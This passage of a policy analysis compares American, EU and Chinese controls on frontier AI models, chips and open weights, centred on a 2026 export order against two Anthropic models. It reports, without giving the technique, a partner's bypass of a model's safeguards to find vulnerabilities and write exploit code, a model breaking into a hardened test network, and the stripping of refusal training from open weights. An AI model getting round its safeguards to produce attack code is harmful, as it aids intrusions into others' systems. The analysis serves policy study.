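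The National Security Agency has secret knowledge and long experience of attacking networks, so it could find dangers that CAISI would miss. This is the best argument against civilian control, but the agency can help with the tests without also making the decision. CAISI ran the further tests on GPT-5.6, so a civilian body can evidently do much of the testing.

Other proposals focus on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, outlines transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

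### The European Union's published tier

*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American tests with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level.

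The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to attack it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to regulators. It doesn't need approval before release. The Commission can later demand access to the model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

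| | American order and framework | Conner's proposed law | EU systemic-risk tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Classified cyber threshold | A risk serious enough to justify restricting a model | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation |
| Who decides | Director of the National Security Agency | The president, within limits set by Congress | European Commission |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access | Temporary, with no fixed length | Two weeks to notify, no wait before release |
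| Appeal | None in the order | Courts, and perhaps Congress | The Commission, then EU courts |

The American threshold is based directly on hacking ability, which is closer to what worries both governments than computing power is. But developers in the United States have to ask whether the rules will cover their models, whereas developers in Europe can work this out before training.

The EU tier also includes open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out. Its main weakness is that a provider can put a model on sale after running its own tests, so the Commission may discover a problem only after customers, including any intruders among them, have the model.

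## Export controls on AI models

Export law is compulsory, unlike a review under the June executive order, which developers can decline. A company that exports a controlled item without a required licence risks criminal and civil penalties. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this law to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

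### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or any "foreign person", according to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company not incorporated in the United States. The term therefore included some of Anthropic's own staff, as well as people such as an engineer in Seattle on a work visa.

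The order formally allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company shut off access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had, as it later explained, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also come from customers' internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic can see which company's account sent such a request, but usually not which employee made it or that employee's nationality.

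More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent him twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded.

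Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the safer one stayed off the market. That makes sense if officials were worried about unknown users, since they had a list of the organisations getting Mythos 5 and no such list for Fable 5.

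On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

It is unclear how far the reversal was conditional. The 26 June letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted, did not elaborate. Anthropic itself listed more commitments, promising officials early access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research. It also kept coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed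 a licence to supply them. Semafor had reported American concern that one earlier recipient, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that one of Anthropic's partners found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that the government heard about it. Anthropic says the partner was Amazon, which is one of its main investors and supplies it with computing power.

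*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he presented export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

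Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, described a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. By 30 June, the company had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and given more detail. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

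Anthropic's explanation is that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the bypass allowed only requests within that margin.

If these tests are right, the order denied foreign spies help they could already get from a Chinese model. The tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a prompt that reveals minor flaws in one codebase might reveal serious ones in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has not published anything that would let outsiders judge. Anthropic's two statements also do not address the claim that it refused to fix or withdraw the model, which the House members asked Lutnick about.

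One detail in Anthropic's favour is its report that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the emergency order.

The fix was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so settling the dispute also inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

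Anthropic's draft scale would rate a jailbreak's severity on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. Sacks and Anthropic disagree mainly about the second, because Sacks described a general weapon and Anthropic described one borderline behaviour.

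### From a private letter to a licence requirement

Exporters can look up controlled items, such as jet engines, on a published list, but the Commerce Department can also control an item by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for that item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often before publishing a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, whereas those earlier letters concerned particular customers.

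Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 744.22) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use. It applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

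According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The first provision matches that reason, but it doesn't obviously justify a ban on Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

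Section 744.22 restricts exports based on who receives them, like the rule that applies to an ordinary engine when the buyer is a foreign air force. An engine maker knows its buyer and can refuse that one sale, but Anthropic mostly didn't know the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users, so the department treated all foreigners as possible routes to a spy agency.

The second provision isn't tied to particular countries, but it requires the department to follow a procedure. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as section 4817(b)(2) requires, before identifying the two models as an emerging technology. If it hadn't, they asked what allowed it to skip those steps.

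Even if both provisions apply, the department has to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Sending an item abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, which counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opens a file of controlled model weights, Anthropic has in effect exported the weights to Canada. If the same engineer instead worked for a customer and asked Fable 5 to review some code, the model would return text and the weights would stay where they were.

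### Does answering a prompt release the model?

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to a technology, because the technology has not been revealed. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

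The Bureau had also taken this view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the Bureau's website in June.

The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, the training of a competing model on another model's answers. If a developer can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, providing those answers starts to look like providing the technology. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this risk, since it has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way.

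The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and it is translated into object code for a computer to run. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly work back from object code to something like the source, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

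That comparison seems right for an individual user. It is less convincing for a laboratory that runs thousands of accounts to collect answers, because the copying is then actual rather than potential. That is a reason to stop mass collection, which a provider can look for in its traffic, but not a reason to treat one Canadian developer's request to fix a bug as an export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and all access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, and could shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

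His theory about outputs starts from the legal definition of technology, which covers information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If equipment or software for cyberattacks is on the control list and a model explains how to build it, the explanation could itself be controlled technology. The provider would plainly have released that technology by sending the answer to the user.

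The Harvard essay accepts that this would avoid the release problem but argues that the June order would still be flawed. Lutnick's letter controlled the two models rather than particular answers, and it named no controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Access to answers that a model hasn't written yet also looks like "potential access," which the Bureau has said is not a release. The entry for engine technology is more precise because it describes turbine blades, and a company can tell whether its know-how is required to make them. Anthropic had no equivalent description to check its models' answers against.

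Rozenshtein argues that whether dangerous outputs could justify a complete ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they do, the government can control only the few dangerous answers, but otherwise the case for cutting off access as a precaution is stronger. He called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which takes the published text into account, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's view is more convincing, mainly because of the Bureau's own past statements.

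Congress may have doubted the Bureau's authority too. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt.

Sanctions law is another possibility, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency powers behind most sanctions exempt "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Harvard essay concludes that sanctions would have been an even weaker basis for the order.

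### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company lost access to the model because it employs developers in Canada. It argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that the model and its answers were exempt informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company also claimed the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

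Legion dropped the case after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but no court has decided whether answering a prompt can be an export. The Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another developer at any time, and the developer would have to comply before contesting it.

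### The earlier attempt to list model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and excluded weights already published.

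The entry for model weights above a compute threshold was much closer to how export law treats engines. Weights are a definite object, and a developer knows roughly how much computation it has used, so it could work out in advance whether it would need a licence. Like any compute threshold, the entry would have become outdated. It was also aimed at the theft or transfer of a whole model, and an intruder abroad using Fable 5 only to find a flaw in a hospital's software would not have needed the weights.

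The Trump administration never enforced the entry. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Sources disagree about the rule's formal status. The Harvard essay says the department rescinded it, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also describes 4E091 as an entry the Bureau doesn't currently enforce.

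The administration gave up a public rule with a numerical threshold and a year later used a private letter without one. The letter also reached further. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before it could have referred to AI models of this kind.

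Mayer Brown suggests the Bureau could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Developers would at least know which technical features worry the government. This would be clearly better than a letter to one company, but the Bureau would still have to decide whether the control covered a model's weights, its answers or access to it.

### China's Announcement No. 48

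China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls on 16 October 2026. Announcement No. 48 from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biopharmaceuticals and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

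Companies can't export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The proposal would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. So Chinese officials are trying to separate attack from defence, roughly by distinguishing an exploit from a list of flaws. This distinction may work for a specialised tool, but it will be harder to apply to a general model that can both find vulnerabilities and write malicious code.

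For large models, the draft sets three alternative thresholds, according to the magazine journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the ten best models in the world.

The rule is harder to avoid because a model is covered if it meets any one of the thresholds. A developer that trains a small model very efficiently could stay under the first two and still be caught by the third, a top-ten ranking. But a model could also drop out of the top ten without any change to the model itself. ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because its weights are public, and the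 proposal excludes technology already in the public domain.

Agents are subject to separate tests. One covers planning systems that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90% success rate on the individual steps. These thresholds are more specific than anything known about the American framework, though developers could dispute which jobs to measure them on.

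The draft mostly does not restrict hosted access. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an app, website or developer interface would not count as exporting the model's technology, according to a ministry spokesperson cited in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026). Installing the model on computers abroad would count, but a company that installs it on its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence because it keeps control of the weights.

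Publishing a model's weights could also qualify for an automatic licence, which is approved more or less on filing. Oddly, a Chinese company might then face a full review before installing a closed model for one foreign bank, but hardly any review before releasing an equally strong model to everyone. The spokesperson presented the easier treatment as support for open-source development, so keeping strong models out of foreign hands is probably not the draft's main purpose.

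Since 16 October, the announcement has required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The ministry can also notify companies that other kinds of export need registration. Such a notice is a little like an "is informed" letter, but it requires information instead of a licence. According to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry requires registration to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against possible risks.

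The rule on foreign owners fits a recent case. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it was independent again. 荣 argues that the case helped push the government towards the new controls. The concern in that case was losing a valuable company and its know-how, whereas the order against Anthropic was about what foreign users might do with a model that remained under American control.

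### Which parts of a hosted service the rules reach

| | Letter of 12 June | Entry 4E091 | Announcement No. 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence | Licence at 10²⁶ operations or more | Registration now; licence under the draft, sometimes automatic |
| Answering a foreign user's prompt | Licence, on a legal theory no court has tested | Not covered | Not covered |
| Selling the developer to a foreign owner | Not addressed | Not addressed | Registration now |

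Export controls on model weights are the easiest to justify and to obey, because a developer can secure the weights file and knows when it has sent a copy abroad. These controls protect against a foreign laboratory obtaining its own copy, but not against a foreign hacker using the model through an ordinary account.

The June letter was the only measure meant to stop that intruder, and it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to carry it out exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian repairing a hospital's booking software lost access. The 26 June exemption was better designed because it depended on which organisation would use the model. It was a form of vetted access that used a government list instead of the company's own.

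Export controls on a model's outputs would target the danger most closely, because they would cover an exploit but not an ordinary bug fix. Officials cannot license each answer before a model sends it, so the provider would have to judge every request as it arrived, using the same kind of classifier that Anthropic already runs. Export law would then mainly add a penalty for the classifier's mistakes.

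## Controls on chips and on open-weight models

Officials can control the processors that run AI models, even though they can't license every answer a model gives. Like a jet engine, and unlike a file of model weights, an advanced AI chip is a physical object that must cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. Its speed can be measured, and few companies can make one. Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading chips on general sale, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them.

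Because only a few factories make advanced chips, officials can also check orders there before the chips are made. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out rules to help chip factories recognise suspicious orders and vet new customers.

A chip's speed does not show what it will be used for. The El Capitan supercomputer in California, which simulates nuclear weapons, runs on processors from AMD's MI300 series, and AMD sells chips from the same series to cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the restrictions by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance, while also aiming not to "unduly interfere with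 commercial trade". Chips are easy to count, but their civilian and military uses are hard to separate because a retailer, a university and a weapons laboratory can all want the same chip.

### The November 2026 rule

Before November, an exporter already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May. But under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, data centres could let customers rent remote access to chips that they would have needed a licence to receive, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

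BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

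BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, close to Nvidia's H200. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 750 such chips. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

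That is a low threshold for a rule about advanced models. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers many customers too small to train a frontier model. BIS also wanted to limit who can run advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

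The main licence requirements are:

| Situation | Main exception |
| --- | --- |
| Chips going to a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau | Computing for commercial recommender systems |
| A data centre that starts supplying this much after it has the chips | The same |
| Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files reports |

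BIS added the five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. It will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the unused entry for model weights.

The rule regulates the chip and makes the licence depend on who will use it remotely, without declaring renting to be an export. BIS therefore mostly avoids the unsettled issue of whether it can regulate remote access itself. The argument for BIS's authority is weaker for data centres that already served Chinese companies, since no chip has to move. BIS gave them 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters mainly to operators who want to buy more American chips.

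The rule was also unusual in that, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule took effect without the usual public comment period beforehand, though BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

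### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopper sees or the next post in a feed, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption covers only computing used exclusively for recommenders and comes with reporting requirements.

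These systems earn a lot of money. *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Chinese retailer's model that combines 17 predictions about shoppers into one ranking. The model raised the value of goods sold by 0.36%, a small share of a very large amount. Without an exemption, Chinese retailers and their foreign landlords could have lost a good deal of business under the rule, for little gain in security.

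The exemption is meant to distinguish chips by their use, which nobody can determine by inspecting the hardware. Export law similarly gives two identical jet engines the same classification and then checks the buyer. But a retailer can load a different program onto its chips in minutes, far faster than an airline could turn its engines into bomber engines. If a retailer rented 10,000 chips as fast as the H200 for recommendations and diverted them for a month, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations at 40% of top speed.

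A regulator couldn't detect this from the size of the installation. Meta trained its advertising recommender, GEM, on thousands of processors (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*). The model's general design may not help much either, since *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls GEM a foundation model and describes its approach as inspired by large language models.

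Signed statements from customers are the cheapest check but also the easiest to fake. Data centre operators could add records of when the chips are busy. Chips running a recommender for live shoppers should be busiest when people are shopping, whereas chips training a language model run at full load for weeks. But recommenders need training too, and the two kinds of training could look much the same from outside.

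An inspector who could read the code and test the finished model could easily tell a product ranker from a program that writes software. But that access would also expose some of the retailer's most valuable trade secrets to American officials or their agents, a problem Vaynman and Volpe also found in arms control. An independent auditor might make this access tolerable. The word "exclusively" also helps, because it makes any other program on the cluster a violation, and an auditor can check a cluster reserved for one purpose more easily than a shared one.

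BIS's premise is also open to dispute. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business and bar the buyer from cooperating with TikTok's Chinese owner on the recommendation algorithm. Lawmakers evidently thought some recommenders could be a security problem. Still, a shopping site's product ranker can't be used to hack a hospital, and the exemption seems reasonable if the reports are detailed enough to audit.

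### The argument over chip limits

Supporters of export controls can point to a large gap in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries or show how much of the difference export controls caused. But it suggests that Chinese developers would gain a lot from buying or renting more American chips.

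More computing power lets a laboratory train larger models, run more experiments and operate more copies of a model at once. Limits on chips could therefore hold back a government that wanted thousands of AI agents to attack networks in parallel, but they do much less to stop a single intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network at a median cost of $168, and no plausible chip rule would keep a criminal from getting that much computing power.

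The small military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe need few advanced chips. Better algorithms also weaken chip controls, because each year developers get more capability from the same hardware. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading closed ones despite four years of chip controls. Opponents take this as evidence that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that the gap would be smaller without the controls, but neither side can observe that scenario.

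Smuggling weakens the controls further. Johnson cites reports that an associate of the company Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance American AI chips. Its trade ministry told reporters in November that it was checking whether chips imported by another company, Speedmatrix, had left the country lawfully, according to EconoTimes.

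The new requirement for five countries is a response to diversion, but it also burdens honest buyers. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one if the exporter files reports. Singapore's government said it was looking for ways to keep trusted access for legitimate businesses. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

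The export controls reduce American chip firms' sales, leaving them less money to develop their next chips, and give Chinese customers a reason to support Huawei. The American satellite export rules of 1999 similarly gave customers a reason to buy from European suppliers. Huawei's output is limited for now, so the danger to American firms is greater over a decade than over a year.

The administration has itself been undecided about selling chips to China. In January 2026 it eased the rules for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Officials would review exports of these chips from the United States to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, and applicants had to certify that American customers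 had enough supply. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese-owned companies that wanted the chips in other countries (Federal Register, 2026).

That order of preference is odd on security grounds. Once a chip is in China, American officials have little chance of seeing what it does. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Singapore, the chip's owner can keep records, investigate a suspicious customer and cut off access. Renting out chips, unlike selling them, preserves some of the control that a developer keeps through hosted access. The best use of the November rule would be to license rentals on condition that the owners keep good records, since refusing all rentals would push customers towards smuggled chips or Huawei's.

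### After the weights are public

Chip limits are least effective against a model that is already trained and published. Stored at one byte each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits in the memory of a dozen H200s. An ordinary customer can rent that many chips by the hour, and a dozen is less than a fiftieth of the threshold in the November rule.

Publishing a model's weights also defeats the safeguards that work for hosted models. A developer can ask for identification before a download, but the first person to pass the check can give the file to anyone. An attacker can run the model without its classifier and undo much of its refusal training with a little more training. The developer also can't recall the weights. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 for every customer at once, but if the developer of an open-weight model published a safer version, an attacker could keep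 using the old one.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at three chokepoints.

The best opportunity to control an open-weight model is before publication, because every later measure has to deal with copies. The developer can test the model with its safeguards removed, filter dangerous biology out of the training data, or delay publication. It could also give access to a small group first and widen access as evidence comes in. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, calls this staged release.

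Most people who use a very large open-weight model will rent access from a hosting service, since few own a dozen H200 chips. The service can filter requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does, and a website that distributes weights can take a file down. These measures would stop casual misuse, but a capable criminal group could keep its own copy.

Controlling access to computing power is the last resort. A cloud company could look for customers using hundreds of copies of a model to attack other people's networks, but a single copy would be easy to miss among ordinary workloads.

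American rules can apply to American hosting sites and cloud providers, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The US government can't require a Chinese laboratory to test a model before publishing it. It could ban the model from American servers, but that would mostly inconvenience Americans, because a hacker abroad would still have the model's weights.

### Constitutional limits on American rules

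A US ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The nearest precedent for controls on open-weight models comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges found that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the opinion never became binding. The judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, because people don't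 read them for that purpose.

Some groups that commented to NTIA thought the First Amendment protects model weights. The Abundance Institute argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

The case for restricting the release of open-weight models has support in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a rule that applied only to models shown in testing to be able to break into networks, but a rule against publishing research about such models would be much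 harder to defend.

The Supreme Court has also set requirements for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and that a judge must decide promptly. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic included no comparable safeguards. If Congress wanted to license the publication of weights, it could require a published test, a short deadline and automatic court review. These safeguards would be worth having even if judges decided that weights were not speech.

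Free speech is only one of the obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight models. In *Loper Bright* (2024), for instance, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. That would weaken a department's case for extending export law to open weights, particularly because export regulations generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. A specific law from Congress would be more likely to survive a court challenge. The Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025, accepting that Congress had a national security reason unrelated to suppressing speech.

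### The case for openness, and what has changed since 2024

NTIA set out three approaches to open weights: restrict them, monitor them while building the ability to respond, or accept and even promote them. The agency recommended monitoring because it did not think the evidence at the time justified restrictions.

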